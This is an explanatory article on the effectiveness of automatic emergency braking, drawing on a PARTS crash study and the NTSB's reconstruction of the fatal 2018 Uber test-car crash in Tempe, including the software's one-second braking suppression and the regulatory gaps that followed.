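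PARTS suggested that the effect on the worst rear-end crashes is smaller because these can involve high speeds and impaired drivers. For all rear-end crashes, the reduction was larger in newer cars, rising from 45.5 percent for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6 percent for 2021–2023. The study's summary gives these figures as 44 and 53 percent, without explaining the difference.

The narrow intervals allow only for chance, and several other factors could have shifted the estimates:

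- Every car with emergency braking also had a collision warning, so the study can't separate the effect of automatic braking from that of alerting the driver.
- PARTS knew which cars left the factory with the system, but not whether it was on at the time of the crash. If a tenth of drivers had switched it off, a 49 percent average would mean about 55 percent for the rest.
- Careful drivers may be more likely to buy the system. They hit fewer cars but still get hit from behind, so the method would credit the system with some of their caution.
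- New cars tend to crash less often for other reasons. PARTS subtracted a correction for this from model year 2020 onwards, when few cars without the system remained for comparison.

The method can also make a system look more effective when its false alarms cause crashes, a weakness that matters particularly for shields. If a false alarm makes a car brake on a clear road, the driver behind may hit it, and PARTS would count that crash as a sign of more driving. PARTS supported its assumption with research that used distances travelled. The effect would also have to be very large to change the conclusion. If false braking raised the number of cars struck from behind by 5 percent, the true reduction in striking crashes would be 46.6 percent. With a 20 percent increase, it would be 38.9 percent.

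The evidence that emergency braking prevents rear-end crashes is strong, but it comes from cars that people drive. A neural network driving the car may make different mistakes from a human driver.

### One second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

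The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The table gives the main steps, with speeds converted to metres per second.

| Time before impact | Speed | Software's label for the pedestrian | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 19.9 m/s | Unknown object | None, treated as stationary |
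| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 20.0 m/s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | None |
| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | None, treated as stationary |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | Unknown object, partly in the lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Suppression ends, alert sounds, gradual slowing planned |

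The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Without a record of her movement, it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to handle people who cross away from a crosswalk.

Once the software recognised the emergency, a rule called action suppression took effect. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. The software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the rule because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

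Like a shield, action suppression checked a command and blocked it, in this case to prevent needless braking. The rule delayed braking by a second for confirmation, and it applied only when gentler braking was no longer enough. A second's delay matters little when a collision is five seconds away, but in Tempe it used up five sixths of the remaining time.

After the second was up, the car braked if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. In the most dangerous cases, when the collision could no longer be prevented this way, it only sounded an alert and slowed gradually, although hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The NTSB concluded that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

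The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency, and it hit her at 17.4 m/s (39 mph). According to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed to about 13.6 m/s. Much of that remaining speed would have been due to the limit on how quickly braking could increase, because the car needed more than a second to reach full braking. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 9.6 m/s.

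Earlier recognition would have helped most. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within its normal limits. A shield that used the same labels and path predictions would also have reacted too late.

### Two backups that failed to act

Uber relied mainly on the operator in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when suppression began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for most of the last six seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight section of road.

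The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which used separate software and could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it during automated driving. The Volvo system's radar operated on the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brake module couldn't prioritize between the two systems if both sent commands.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. It would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Uber's software detected the emergency only 0.2 seconds later, but then delayed braking. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

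These results come from the manufacturer and assume that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the system's stated upper limit for pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, which provided some independent support. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

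PARTS found an 8.5 percent reduction for pedestrian braking, far smaller than Volvo's 17 successes in 20. The two figures measure different things, because PARTS included many braking systems and a wide range of frontal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, and counted a slower collision as a failure if it still caused an injury. Still, the difference is a good reason not to treat a simulation with perfect sensors as a forecast of performance on the road.

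### More braking after the crash

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a different balance between false alarms and missed hazards. It had removed action suppression in stages and allowed braking to increase four times as fast. The car now braked hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere.

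Volvo's emergency braking also stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both try to brake. A separate shield needs such rules because two safe systems can interfere if they control the same brakes.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. Both claims come from the company, and the second rests on limited testing, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph and about 29 metres from 45 mph, the speed Uber had allowed in Tempe. The slower car can wait longer before it has to brake hard, so the loop provides little evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

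The company's earlier crash records are also inconclusive. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking could cause such crashes, but so could inattentive drivers, and the cause can't be determined from the count alone.

### What US regulators required in 2019

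When the NTSB completed its report in 2019, no federal standard required evidence that an automated car's safety checks worked. NHTSA had set no mandatory standards for collision warnings, emergency braking or automated driving, and had not proposed a way to test whether automated driving met a minimum level of performance. It invited developers to submit a voluntary safety self-assessment covering 12 topics, including how a car detects and responds to objects and what it does when its software fails, but it did not approve or reject the assessments.

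Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review each company's plans before granting a permit.

A general description of the Tempe car's emergency braking could have satisfied such a requirement without revealing the problem. To find the problem, a reviewer would have needed to know about the one-second delay, what triggered it and the speeds at which Uber had tested it. The reviewer would also have needed counts of needless and missed braking from the same test drives, because a company can reduce one by accepting more of the other.
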